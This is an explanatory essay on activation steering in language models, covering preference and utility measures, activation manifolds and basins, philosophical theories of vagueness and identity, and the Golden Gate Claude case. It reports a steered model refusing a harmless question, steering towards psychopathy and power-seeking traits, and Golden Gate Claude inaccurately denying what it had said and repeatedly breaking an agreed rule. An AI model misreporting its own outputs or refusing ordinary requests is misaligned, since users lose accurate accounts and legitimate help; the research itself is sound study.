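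The S-shaped curve held less reliably for whole concepts, "more often true than false" in the paper's words. A judge model labelled 384 completions at each strength and had to answer yes if any word connected with the concept appeared, even in nonsensical text. A page that only repeated "happiness" would therefore count as expressing joy. This helps explain why the measured trait can keep rising here when it falls in other studies. Some curves dipped in the middle because punctuation marks had become the most likely tokens. In a small Gemma model, the judge also counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, which produced a false early rise in the curve. Stricter instructions removed most of that rise.

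### Preference and utility

A judged trait score is ambiguous once the text breaks down, so Xu and colleagues define two quantities that can be calculated from the model's probabilities without generating text. Preference is the model's leaning towards the trait, whether or not it can still express it well. Utility is its ability to produce a valid answer to the task, whichever way the answer leans. In their example, the task is to write a restaurant review. A glowing review and a scathing one show opposite preferences but equal utility. A string of disconnected food words has low utility, and so does a fluent answer that offers a computer program instead of a review.

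To measure both, they write two answers to each question, one with the trait and one without, and record the probability the model gives to each.

Preference = log (probability of the answer with the trait ÷ probability of the other answer)

Utility = log (U ÷ (1 − U)), where U is the sum of the two probabilities

Suppose the model gives the positive review a probability of 0.02 and the negative one 0.06. Its preference is −1.1 and its utility −2.4. If steering swaps the two probabilities, preference becomes +1.1 and utility stays the same, which would be a pure change of character. If stronger steering reduces the positive review's probability to 0.003 and the negative one's to 0.0001, preference rises to 3.4 and utility falls to −5.8. The model now leans further towards praise but is much less likely to write either review.

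This is the clearest formal separation of "changed" from "broken" in the steering literature, but it depends on the two answers the researchers wrote. A model steered to talk like a pirate might give both answers a low probability and write a good third one, so its utility score would fall even though nothing was broken. The formulas also assume that preference and utility are independent, which is part of what needs to be tested.

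Xu and colleagues measured preference and utility in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using questions about psychopathic tendencies, questions about power-seeking, and ten concepts from a public steering benchmark. Preference rose in a nearly straight line at small steering strengths, bent in a transitional range, and then levelled off. Utility was at or near its highest with no steering, declined gradually as steering grew stronger in either direction, and then also levelled off. In some cases it rose slightly with a little steering before it declined.

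They found similar curves for two other ways of changing a model. One is fine-tuning (further training) of the weights in part of the network. The other is LoRA, a less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Both amount to adding something to the activations, and a researcher can scale the addition up or down as with a steering vector. Unlike a steering vector, which adds the same thing for every input, these methods make an addition that depends on the input.

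Interventions that adapt to the input cause damage similar to that from adding one fixed vector everywhere. This supports the view that the mechanism sets the line, because it suggests that the damage comes from limits in the model rather than from the crudeness of a fixed vector.

### The activation manifold

To explain the curves, Xu and colleagues assume that training confines a model's activations on ordinary inputs to a thin region of activation space, the activation manifold. They also assume that the later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it lies from this manifold, and that this is the main cause of the loss of ability. They call this reliability "validity" and give it a value between 0 and 1.

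Steering moves an activation along a straight line, and the manifold is presumably curved or bounded, so the line sooner or later leaves it. For the average validity at strength α, Xu and colleagues choose the form

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here α₀ is the strength at which the line crosses the manifold, L sets how far the activation can go before validity drops noticeably, and p sets how fast it drops after that. Positive and negative steering have separate values of all three. If α₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, validity is 0.94 at a strength of 0.5, 0.5 at a strength of 2, and 0.1 at a strength of 6.

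Steering then has two effects on preference. It pushes the activation towards the trait, which adds a term proportional to α, and it lowers validity, which shrinks the whole signal:

preference = (kα + c)·D(α) + b

where k, c and b are constants. At small strengths D is close to 1 and preference rises in a straight line. Further out the loss of validity takes over. For utility they assume that the steering direction is at right angles to whatever direction represents competence, so that only the loss of validity remains:

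utility = c′·D(α) + b′

These formulas fit the measured curves very well. Xu and colleagues measure the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a curve no better than a flat line at the average. R² is above 0.95 in most settings, and the lowest value for a steering vector is 0.93.

A good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the preference formula has up to nine adjustable constants: three for each side of zero, and k, c and b. Depending on p, the same formula can level off, keep rising or fall back. A better test is to fit the curve on one set of questions and see whether it predicts the results on another. For utility under steering vectors, the R² on this test was at least 0.96 in 17 of 18 cases and 0.37 in the other. Preference was less predictable. Its R² was mostly between 0.65 and 0.99 but −0.14 in one case, which is worse than a flat line. For the fine-tuned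 weights, it went as low as −12. The 0.37 and the −0.14 both came from difference-of-means vectors on the psychopathy questions. The theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues covers this kind of vector.

Xu and colleagues used their analysis to design SPLIT, a training method that is meant to strengthen a trait while delaying the loss of utility. It trains the intervention on both answers to each question. One part of the training objective keeps both answers probable to protect utility. The other part penalises the model until the answer with the trait is more probable than its counterpart by a set margin. On the benchmark concepts, a SPLIT vector in the Gemma model scored 1.65 out of 2 on a combined measure of trait, relevance and fluency. A difference-of-means vector scored 1.06, and the best competing method, RePS, scored 1.56. However, RePS was slightly ahead for two of the three kinds of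 intervention in Gemma, and in the Qwen model SPLIT led RePS by only 1.650 to 1.641 on 80 test questions.

SPLIT shows that an experimenter can get more of a trait with the same damage by choosing a better direction. It doesn't show that the manifold account is correct, since the training objective doesn't refer to a manifold. Someone who rejected that account could have designed the same method to keep both answers likely.

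### Two places where a line could be

The theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggests that a model is broken when its output no longer depends on the prompt. This criterion is appealing because a model that gives the same output to every prompt is not answering, and experimenters can check for this without a judge by comparing output probabilities across prompts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues come close to drawing the line this way. They advise experimenters to search for a good strength only below the point of "clear degeneration", which they describe as output that has become effectively independent of the prompt or probability that has concentrated on a few tokens, and then to choose within that range according to how much loss of quality they will accept.

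Xu and colleagues' account suggests a different line, at the edge of the activation manifold, the region where the model normally operates. Steering would change the character if it moved the activations elsewhere within that region, and break it if it pushed them outside. This is closer to how most people think about the question, because it explains why a gloomy or rude model can still be intact. The training data included gloomy and rude texts, so some ordinary activations correspond to them.

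### Whether the prompt stops mattering in time

Models fail well before their output stops depending on the prompt. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, which answers had collapsed at a given strength still depended on the prompt. Claude 3 Sonnet's garbled answer about the nurse also stayed close to the prompt's subject.

Geometry supports the same conclusion. Leaving aside what later layers add, a vector at right angles to the activation and ten times as long turns the activation by about 84 degrees rather than 90, so a trace of the prompt remains. The trace shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/α, where α is the steering strength, and doesn't disappear at any finite strength. Most experiments use relative strengths below 1. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) is at the high end and finds that a steering vector often needs to be at least as long as the activation. A vector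 of equal length would still leave the activation pointing halfway between its old direction and the vector's.

The limit therefore correctly describes where the scale ends, but most of the damage happens before that point. A defender of this view could instead draw the line at "effectively independent of the prompt", but someone would again have to choose how much dependence is enough.

Another problem with the simple model is that it treats concepts as separate lists of words. Joy might roughly work as a list, but honesty doesn't, and neither does an opinion on abortion, because people on both sides use mostly the same words. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that abstract concepts rarely match well-defined sets of tokens. This kind of model also makes it hard to tell a strong trait from ruined text. When "ecstatic" reaches 0.89 in the example, the steering has succeeded as fully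 as the theory can represent, but the language model does almost nothing else.

In the simple model, the rate at which damage grows with strength equals the distance steering has already moved the average log-odds. At a strength of 0.65 in the example, the average has moved from 0.40 to 1.00, so damage grows by 0.60 per unit of strength. At a strength of 2, it grows by 2.35 per unit. The same shift produces both the trait and the damage, and there is no strength at which one stops and the other begins.

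### Whether the manifold has an edge

Xu and colleagues assume the manifold exists but never locate it or calculate how far a steered activation is from it, which is a problem for using it to draw the line. They observe that utility declines as steering strength increases, and they attribute the decline to distance from the manifold. They list as a limitation that very large or diverse models may have no such well-structured region.

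Even in their own account, the manifold has no sharp edge. Validity declines smoothly with distance from it, and someone would have to choose the radius in its definition, within which ordinary activations lie with high probability. Weak steering also sometimes raised utility slightly, and they suggest this is because the unsteered activation may not lie exactly on the manifold for utility. But the manifold is by definition where ordinary activations lie, so this explanation requires either a looser definition or two different manifolds.

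*Steering at the Source* (2026) challenges the assumption that one declining quantity drives all the losses. In its experiments, steering a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model towards personas made coherence collapse in a way that falling knowledge and fluency scores did not predict, and an instruction-following test missed the early breakdowns. If a single loss of validity caused all the losses, these abilities should decline more or less together. Coherence also collapsed earlier and more steeply when the model was steered towards an extreme persona than towards a neutral one. The formula of Xu and colleagues can fit that difference, because it has separate constants for each direction, but it doesn't explain it.

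*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tries to fit the region directly for small tasks, such as working out which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along the fitted curve moved the model's answers smoothly from one day to the next, while steering in a straight line took its output probabilities far from any it would normally produce. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds much the same for activations that represent the average of a set of numbers. Both results support the idea that ordinary activations lie on a curved surface and that straight-line steering leaves it. But days of the week and averages have an obvious order, and it isn't clear that a temperament does.

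For full-length text, the *Generative Meta-Model* paper trains a second model on a large number of ordinary activations and uses it to move steered activations back towards the normal region while keeping their meaning. It reports that this improves the steering of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which is some of the better evidence that distance from ordinary activations contributes to the damage. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average activation adjusted for how much activations vary in each direction. The researchers choose the number that marks the line, and the paper reports how performance changes as they vary it. Other work sets the limit by looking at the text. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) uses, for each model, the strongest dose at which three quarters of the replies pass checks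 for length, repetition and variety of vocabulary, provided that the dose also shifts the content as intended.

### Basins in activation space

The newest and most direct search for a boundary inside the model is *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), by Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, most of them at Goodfire, the company behind Auto Steer. They start from the observation that models withstand a good deal of steering, and suspect that the later layers pull disturbed activations back towards regions that produce coherent text.

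To test this, they rotate an activation step by step through a full circle, keeping its length the same, and pass each rotated version through several layers. The layers are squeezing neighbouring activations together where a small turn at the input makes little difference at the output, and pulling them apart where it makes a large difference. A basin is a region of squeezing with pulling apart at its edges, so an activation that drifts a little inside it will end up close to where it would have been without the drift.

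They tested this on Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Between two activations from real text there was usually a barrier, a stretch where the layers pull nearby activations apart. There was generally no barrier between artificial activations, even those with the same averages and pattern of variation as the real ones. Barrier height separated real pairs from artificial ones with scores of 0.94 to 0.996, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is a measured difference between regions where activations normally occur and regions that are only statistically similar, which a fitted decay curve doesn't provide.

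Using the same method, Finlayson and colleagues found that a Llama model has one basin for activations from answers that comply with a request and another for answers that refuse. They asked the model why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its answer into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the later, unsteered tokens of its answer also fell in that basin.

They also found separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek, and used them to choose the strength. When they steered English text towards Chinese with a fixed strength tuned in advance, the model picked a Chinese token 75% of the time on a type of text that the tuning had not covered. Choosing the strength for each token so that it landed at the bottom of the neighbouring basin raised this to 78%. The best strength for each token, which they could find only by trying them all, gave 82%. The gain from 75% to 78%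 is small but statistically reliable, and the method needed no tuning except for a rare fallback.

This is evidence that the model's own computation creates boundaries. But the boundaries Finlayson and colleagues found separate complying from refusing and English from Chinese, all of which are intact ways of behaving. A model that has crossed one of these boundaries has changed, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it has broken. The researchers do propose that steering can fail by overshooting a basin, but they tested this by counting Chinese tokens, not by checking whether the text made sense.

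The pull towards normal regions also complicates the idea of an edge. When Finlayson and colleagues inserted artificial activations, these behaved more like real ones as they passed through further layers. An activation can therefore be outside the normal region at the steered layer and back inside it by the end, so being outside at one layer isn't enough to make a model broken. Whether the model breaks would depend on whether the remaining layers can bring the activation back, which depends on how many are left and probably on the direction of the push. Finlayson and colleagues describe their work as largely exploratory, and they haven't yet measured the point at which the layers can no longer do this.

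## The view that there is only a sliding scale

Researchers studying model internals have found squeezing layers, curved regions and an upper limit on damage, but no strength at which a changed model becomes a broken one. The simplest explanation is that no such strength exists. On this view, stronger steering does more damage, and "broken" just means more damage than a particular user will accept.

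The argument for a sliding scale starts with weak steering. In the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, any steering raises cross-entropy, at first roughly with the square of the strength. If any increase counted as breaking the model, every steered model would be broken. "Broken" therefore has to mean too large an increase, and how large is too large depends on what the model is for. For example, a novelist who wants a gloomy narrator can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a hospital.

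This part of the argument is weak because cross-entropy also counts a change of character as a loss. A model steered towards joy gives joyful words more probability than they have in ordinary text, so it predicts ordinary text less well even if its writing is flawless. In the simple model, where training is perfect, the rise in cross-entropy equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. A rise at the smallest strength therefore shows little more than that steering has changed the model's probabilities. Capability tests are less open to this objection, and Claude 3 Sonnet's MMLU accuracy stayed roughly flat at low strengths.

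### Pass marks

The better practical argument is that experimenters already choose for themselves where to draw the line. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* takes its pass mark of 50 out of 100 from earlier work. On the judge's scale, a 50 means an answer is partly coherent but confused or rambling. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* sets the mark at 85 for both fluency and adherence to the prompt, and reports the largest effect among the strengths that pass. An answer scoring 70 therefore passes in the first paper, but a steering strength whose answers average 70 is too high in the second.

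Raj also chose to compare each limit on lost accuracy (one, three or five percentage points) with the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy, on whichever of three tests comes out worst. A test with fewer questions gives a wider interval, so using one can lower the highest permitted strength even though the model is the same.

In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), the experimenter sets a target for average coherence, and a binary search finds the steering strength that meets it. The search starts with strengths from 0 to 10 and tests the middle one. If average coherence is above the target, the search continues in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half, until the remaining range is narrower than 0.01. Any target that the model can reach yields a strength, and nothing in the procedure favours one target over another. According to *Information-Theoretic Design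 of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), the best setting depends on how much loss of fluency and format is tolerable, which the final objective determines.

### The two-step rule

The advice of Taimeskhanov and colleagues to stay below the point of clear degeneration, written α*, and then to limit the loss of quality amounts to a two-step rule. It combines a limit in the model with a limit set by the user. Among the strengths up to α*, the experimenter picks the one that produces the most of the trait within a quality budget:

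maximise p(α) subject to ΔCE(α) ≤ ε and 0 ≤ α ≤ α*

Here p(α) is the probability of the target concept, ΔCE(α) is the rise in cross-entropy, and ε is the budget, the largest rise the user will accept.

In the simple model, p(α) always increases with strength, so the rule returns the strongest setting that the budget allows, unless α* comes first. The three-word example, in which steering towards joy makes "glad" and "ecstatic" more likely than "tired", shows the effects of two budgets.

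| Budget ε | Strongest permitted α | Probability of "tired" | Probability of a joyful word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

A rise of 0.05 in loss lowers the probability the model gives to the correct next word by a geometric average of about 5%, and a rise of 0.20 lowers it by about 18%. Either could be a reasonable budget. A strength of 0.5 exceeds the stricter budget but not the looser one, and the choice of budget also determines whether the finished model is more likely to be joyful or tired. When the steering is weak, the permitted strength grows with the square root of the budget, so a budget four times as large allows about twice the strength. The ratio here is a little lower, at 1.8, because the loss rises faster than the square of the strength.

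Finding α* takes judgement too. In the example, the probability of "ecstatic" climbs smoothly towards 1 as the strength rises, and someone has to decide at what point the output has collapsed onto a few tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues claim only that the rule narrows the search. In real models the trait score may also peak before the budget runs out. The most useful strength is then the one at the peak, which is not the same as the breaking point.

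### The sorites paradox

An old philosophical argument lies behind the practical one. The sorites paradox, usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the 4th century BC, takes its name from *soros*, the Greek word for heap. One grain of wheat is not a heap. If one grain is not a heap, neither are two, and if two are not, neither are three. Repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that a million grains are not a heap.

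The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) lists three conditions for a sorites argument. The cases must form an ordered series, neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word in question must apply at one end of the series but not at the other. Steering strength seems to meet all three. An experimenter can raise the strength α in steps of 0.001 from 0 until the model produces gibberish, and it is hard to believe that the model is intact at 2.000 and broken at 2.001. But if no single step breaks the model, it must still be intact at the strength where it produces gibberish.

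Whether neighbouring cases differ only slightly depends on what the experimenter measures. A model's next-token probabilities change smoothly with α, but a single answer may change abruptly. A tiny change in the probabilities can replace one word with another, and the rest of the text can then go a different way, including into a loop. Averages over many prompts smooth out these jumps. Character here means a pattern across many prompts, so the paradox applies to it.

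The paradox helps the sliding-scale view only by showing that nobody can point to a step in the series and explain why the change happens there. It doesn't prove that heaps and grains are the same, or that an intact model is the same as one that writes gibberish.

### Parfit's Combined Spectrum

The philosopher Derek Parfit used a series of this kind to ask what it takes for a person to survive. In one version, which *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) calls the Psychological Spectrum, a surgeon can flip any number of switches in Parfit's brain. Each switch removes a few of his memories, adds a few apparent memories of Napoleon's life, and makes his character slightly more like Napoleon's. After two switches, he is more bad-tempered and no longer upset by the sight of people being killed. After all of them, he has no psychological connection with the original Parfit.

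It is hard to believe that one more switch could make the difference between his surviving and ceasing to exist. His brain is still there and still conscious after every switch, so someone might conclude that he survives them all. That reason fails in the Combined Spectrum, where his body changes as well. At the near end, nothing happens to him. At the far end, scientists destroy his brain and body and build an exact replica of Greta Garbo at 30 out of new matter. In between, the more of his cells they replace, the more the resulting person is like Garbo in body and mind.

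Parfit plainly doesn't survive at the far end of the spectrum, so either there is a sharp line or some cases have no answer. A sharp line would mean that a few cells and a memory or two make the difference between life and death, and no evidence could show where the line was. He concludes that in the central cases the question "Would that person be me?" is empty. Someone could know what happened to every cell and memory, and there would be no further fact to settle the question.

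He compares this to a club that stops meeting. Years later, several former members start a club with the same name and rules. Whether it is the same club or a new one just like it is a question about how to describe the facts, and the members may settle it however they like.

This is harder to accept about ourselves than about clubs. In *Personal Identity and Rationality*, Parfit (1982) observes that we tend to think questions about our own identity must have all-or-nothing answers. He argues that this could be true only if identity consisted in something more than the continuities of mind and body, and he denies that it does.

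Parfit still needed a working standard for survival in everyday cases. He counts direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or continuing to hold a belief or desire. There can be any number of these, so he says that nobody can plausibly define exactly how many are enough. But he proposes that there are certainly enough if the number of connections over any day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. He chose half as a sufficient amount and left open whether fewer would be enough.

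### Where steering fits the spectrum and where it doesn't

Steering strengths, like Parfit's cases, are alternatives rather than stages in one operation. The experimenter starts from the same unsteered model each time and adds a different amount of the vector. The model's character corresponds to the psychological connections in Parfit's cases. Each small increase in strength leaves most of the model's tone, values and preferences unchanged, but few of them remain at large strengths. The question "Is this still the same character?" could well be empty at some intermediate strengths.

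The spectrum also shows what evidence would count against the sliding-scale view. Parfit grants that brain damage might have turned out either to leave a person essentially unchanged or to produce a completely new one, with no cases in between, and that this would have been some evidence that identity is all-or-nothing. Likewise, the sliding-scale view requires partly damaged models to exist. Invented facts in otherwise fluent summaries suggest that they do, but the Qwen3.5-27B sweep shows that some of the apparent half-damage may come from averaging good answers with ruined ones.

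The comparison with Parfit's spectrum fails most clearly at the far end. His spectrum ends with Garbo, an intact person with her own memories and temperament, and every case along it contains someone, so the only doubt is who it is. A model steered far enough towards joy repeats a few joyful words whatever the prompt, and there may be no character there at all. The middle cases differ too, because a model in the middle of the steering scale may already be losing the ability to answer, while a person in the middle of Parfit's spectrum need not be missing anything.

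For the same reason, Parfit's half rule can't identify the point where a steered model breaks. Applied to steering, the rule would be that a model keeps its character while at least half of its dispositions remain. A model that talks like a pirate in every answer might fail this test and still write well, but a model that repeats one word would fail it too. The rule measures how much of the original character is left, so it can't separate a changed character from a broken one.

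A closer parallel would be a spectrum on which the surgeon destroys cells and puts nothing in their place. Parfit's reasoning still has some force there, because if a person's existence consists in more basic facts about thoughts, memories and a working brain, then whether anyone is left in the middle cases could be as unclear as who the person is in the middle of the Combined Spectrum. But unlike in the Combined Spectrum, each step here takes away something the person needs. Even if the question is empty in the middle cases, the two ends aren't equally good, and we still have to decide what to do. In *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories*, Suikkanen makes a similar complaint about Parfit himself, whose later moral theories seem to rely on a definite notion of personal identity that his early work had denied in some cases.

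### A sharp line that nobody can find

Epistemicists think a line can exist even if nobody can find it. Timothy Williamson, the best-known of them, holds that vague words have sharp boundaries, fixed in some complicated way by how people use them. On his view, one particular grain turns a non-heap into a heap, but we can't know which. Similarly, there could be an exact steering strength, say 4.317 for a given model and vector, at which the model becomes broken.

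Williamson explains our ignorance by a margin for error. We can know that something is blue only if things very slightly different in colour are also blue. That condition fails next to the boundary, so anyone who classifies a borderline shade correctly has been lucky. People and a judge model agree poorly on middling fluency scores, as epistemicists would expect, but we would expect the same if there were no line.

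Even defenders of epistemicism grant that it is hard to believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Diana Raffman objects that the rule by which a word's use fixes its boundaries would also have to be unknowable, since we could only recognise the right rule by checking that it gave the right boundaries. The problem seems worse for steered models. People have talked about heaps for thousands of years but have called steered models incoherent for only a few, so there is much less usage that could fix an exact boundary.

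Delia Graff Fara defended a version of epistemicism in which the sharp boundary moves with the speaker's interests. Someone choosing a cherry tree for the garden will treat two trees of nearly equal height as the same, because telling them apart isn't worth the trouble. In steering, this resembles the user's budget, since what counts as broken would shift with what the user cares about. Neither form of epistemicism gives an experimenter a number to use, but the margin for error does suggest trusting a strength only if somewhat higher strengths also work.

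### Degrees of being broken

According to degree theories, a sentence can be partly true. For example, "This model is intact" could be wholly true at steering strength 0, true to degree 0.6 at some higher strength, and wholly false when the model writes gibberish.

Degrees of truth can explain the paradox. Suppose there are 1,000 steps and each lowers the truth of "the model is intact" by 0.001. In Jan Łukasiewicz's logic, "if the model is intact at this step, it is intact at the next" is then true to degree 0.999. Each premise seems undeniable because it is almost completely true, but the shortfalls add up, and the argument moves from a complete truth to a complete falsehood.

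Of all the theories of vagueness, this one best fits the sliding-scale view, but it inherits a problem, since someone has to justify the numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that some qualities can't be ranked on a single scale. Two reddish patches may differ in hue and brightness in ways that leave neither redder than the other. The same is true of damage to a model. One steered model may write a fluent summary with invented good news, and another a clumsy but accurate one. Deciding which is more broken means weighing fluency against accuracy, and the weights depend on the user.

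### Vague lines that are still principled

The most common reply to the sliding-scale view is that changed and broken models could differ in the way day and night do. No particular minute separates day from night, but the difference between noon and midnight isn't a matter of taste. Where people need an exact time, they choose one. Astronomers, for instance, end civil twilight when the centre of the sun is 6 degrees below the horizon. They could have chosen 5 or 7 degrees, but they couldn't reasonably have chosen noon.

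Supervaluationism, another theory of vagueness, turns this into a rule. A vague word definitely applies if it applies under every acceptable way of making it precise, and definitely doesn't apply if it applies under none. Each pass mark is one way of making "coherent" precise. In the *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* sweep, the average coherence score at strength 1 would also pass a mark of 85, while the average at strength 5 would fail any sensible mark. So the model is definitely intact at strength 1 and definitely broken at strength 5, and the choice of mark matters only in between. The range of acceptable marks is also vague, but a mark of 3 out of 100 is still outside it.

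The sliding-scale view is therefore right that the exact cutoff is a choice, but wrong if it means that any cutoff would do. The wider the borderline range between a changed character and a broken one, the more room there is to choose. For steering, that range can be wide, and in the same sweep it may cover much of the distance between strengths 1 and 5. In summaries steered towards toxicity, the text was already poor before the trait appeared, so no strength gave clearly good text with the trait.

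The height of the sun explains why noon is clearly day, midnight is clearly night, and dusk is hard to classify. Steering still lacks an equivalent measure, which would have to stay the same when the character changes and fall when the model breaks. Cross-entropy doesn't qualify, because it also rises when a model becomes more cheerful. The utility measure of Xu and colleagues is an attempt at this, but it can also fall when a model gives a good answer of a new kind.

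## The view that a character lasts as long as its responses can be understood

How well people can make sense of a model's answers might be the missing measure, one that holds steady when the character changes and falls when the model breaks. On this view, having a character means responding in a pattern that people can interpret as beliefs, wants and reasons, so the character ends when they no longer can.

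### Davidson on charity and irrationality

The view goes back to two American philosophers, Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. In his 1973 article "Radical Interpretation", Davidson imagines an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts as true and in what circumstances. But whether the speaker accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither.

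The problem also arises between speakers of one language. In another of Davidson's examples, a companion watches a ketch sail past and calls it a handsome yawl, a similar boat with its rear mast further back. We can't tell from his remark alone whether he has misjudged the mast's position or uses "yawl" for what others call a ketch.

Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about plain matters, then looks for meanings that fit this assumption. The interpreter needs the assumption because without it, any remark could express any belief, given a strange enough meaning, and nothing would count as evidence for one reading over another.

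It follows that people can be irrational only against a largely rational background. To call someone's belief foolish, we must first know what the belief is, and we know that only from many other things they think and do that make sense. In "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), Davidson explains irrationality by mental causes that aren't reasons for what they cause. In wishful thinking, for example, wanting something to be true causes a person to believe it but is no reason to believe it. Steering is similar because it also bypasses reasons. If so, a modestly steered model could be an irrational character, but if steering removes too much of the rational background, there is nothing left to call irrational.

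Davidson's interpreter uses only behaviour. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers contrasts this with David Lewis's version of the problem, in which the interpreter starts from all the physical facts about a system. For a language model, those facts would include its activations, so someone who follows Lewis could use measurements of the model's internals as evidence.

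### Dennett on real patterns

Dennett's version starts from the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes him as saying that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

The strategy is useful only if it improves our predictions, though. Dennett points out that we could treat a lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. We would correctly predict that it will stay put, but we could already predict that without mentioning beliefs.

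In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett says that a pattern is real if the data can be described in less space than it takes to list every item. He illustrates this with pictures of the same black and white bars under different amounts of random noise. The bars are still obvious with a little noise, but they disappear with enough.

Suppose a model makes 100 choices between two options. Recording them all takes 100 bits, one for each choice. If the description "it prefers to wait" predicts 90 of the choices, listing the ten exceptions takes only about 51 bits. If it predicts 70, listing the exceptions takes about 91 bits. If it predicts only 50, the description saves no bits. A disposition can therefore be weak but still real, and it fades gradually.

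A short description alone doesn't make a pattern a character, because a model that writes "joy joy joy" whatever the prompt has the shortest description of all. As with the lectern, attributing a love of joy to the model improves no prediction, since "it prints 'joy'" already predicts everything it does. A character is a pattern that an interpreter can predict better by attributing beliefs and wants.

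### Applications to language models

Philosophers have applied these ideas to language models, usually under the name interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define it roughly as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. They discuss cases in which a model uses a new name to refer to something, and argue that beliefs and intentions explain this more easily than the details of the model's workings do. They don't commit to interpretationism, but say that anyone who gives it some credence should become more confident that language models have such states.

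*AI Wellbeing* applies the same test to language agents, programs that combine a language model with a written memory. One such agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and an observer could predict much of what it did from that goal.

Chalmers also offers a more cautious term, "quasi-belief". Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret it, from its behavior, as having the belief. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for the new term. Someone who doubts that a language model believes anything can still ask which quasi-beliefs it has, and that is enough for the question about character.

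None of this work deals with steering strength, and nobody else appears to have applied interpretationism to it, so the view about steering has to be worked out from the general theory.

### Three outcomes behind one score

An interpreter can distinguish three outcomes that a single coherence score combines. A model may have a changed character, with preferences that differ from the original but fit together, so an interpreter who has seen some answers can predict others. One theme may dominate its character, so its answers still respond to the question but keep returning to the same subject. Or it may have no character, because no set of beliefs and wants helps to predict what it writes.

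Models in different states can get the same score of 50 out of 100. A captured model might get it for fluent digressions, and a model near collapse might get it for a sensible opening followed by repeating text.

Two checks can distinguish the outcomes better than a score can. An experimenter can change the question and see whether the answer changes to fit, then correct the model and see whether the correction has any effect. A changed character should pass both checks, a captured one should pass the first but have trouble with the second, and a model with no character should fail both.

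### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known case of capture is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic offered to the public for 24 hours in May 2024. Anthropic made it by strengthening a feature that is active when the model reads about the Golden Gate Bridge or sees a picture of it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had fixed this feature at ten times its maximum normal value, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic didn't give the strength used in the public version when announcing it, and it may have been different. If Anthropic's later study of the same model also measured strength in multiples of a feature's maximum, the paper's strength of 10 was well outside the sweet spot of −5 to 5.

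The replies were fluent. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Its love story was about a car eager to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, and the model first suggested "Golden Gate", citing the bird's orange colour and suspension cables. Each answer suits its question and gives some kind of reason, so an interpreter could guess the next one fairly well.

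The claim to be the bridge is harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that when researchers asked the model about its physical form, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" instead of its usual reply that it has none. But in *golden gate claude, round 1* (riceissa, 2024), a conversation published by a user, the model twice answered "who are you" by saying it was Claude, made by Anthropic. It added that it was fascinated by the bridge. The principle of charity favours the interpretation that makes the most answers fit together. A strong tendency to bring the bridge into any answer with room for it fits these answers better than a settled belief in being a bridge.

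In the same conversation, the model kept poor track of its own digressions. It brought up the bridge in both of its first two replies, and when the user asked why it was obsessed, it denied this. It then claimed that it hadn't mentioned the bridge in its first reply but had "only described views of the iconic bridge". The user proposed a game in which it must not mention the bridge or San Francisco. The model agreed, broke the rule, apologised when the user pointed this out, and broke it again. In the end, it gave up and said that it should embrace the subject.

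An interpreter can read a steered model's failure to follow a rule as weakness of will, a form of irrationality that Davidson thought possible only in an otherwise rational agent. We can describe what goes wrong because the model understands the rule, promises to follow it and treats breaking it as a failure. On this reading, the model still has a character, one with an overpowering preoccupation.

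However, the apologies are weak evidence that the model noticed anything. It opened several replies with "You're absolutely right", including one in which it agreed to something the user hadn't said and denied what the user had said. Apologising when corrected may be a habit that survived the steering. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) describes how the model didn't seem aware of its obsession until it had seen itself mention the bridge repeatedly. In this conversation, even repeated mentions weren't enough without a correction from the user.

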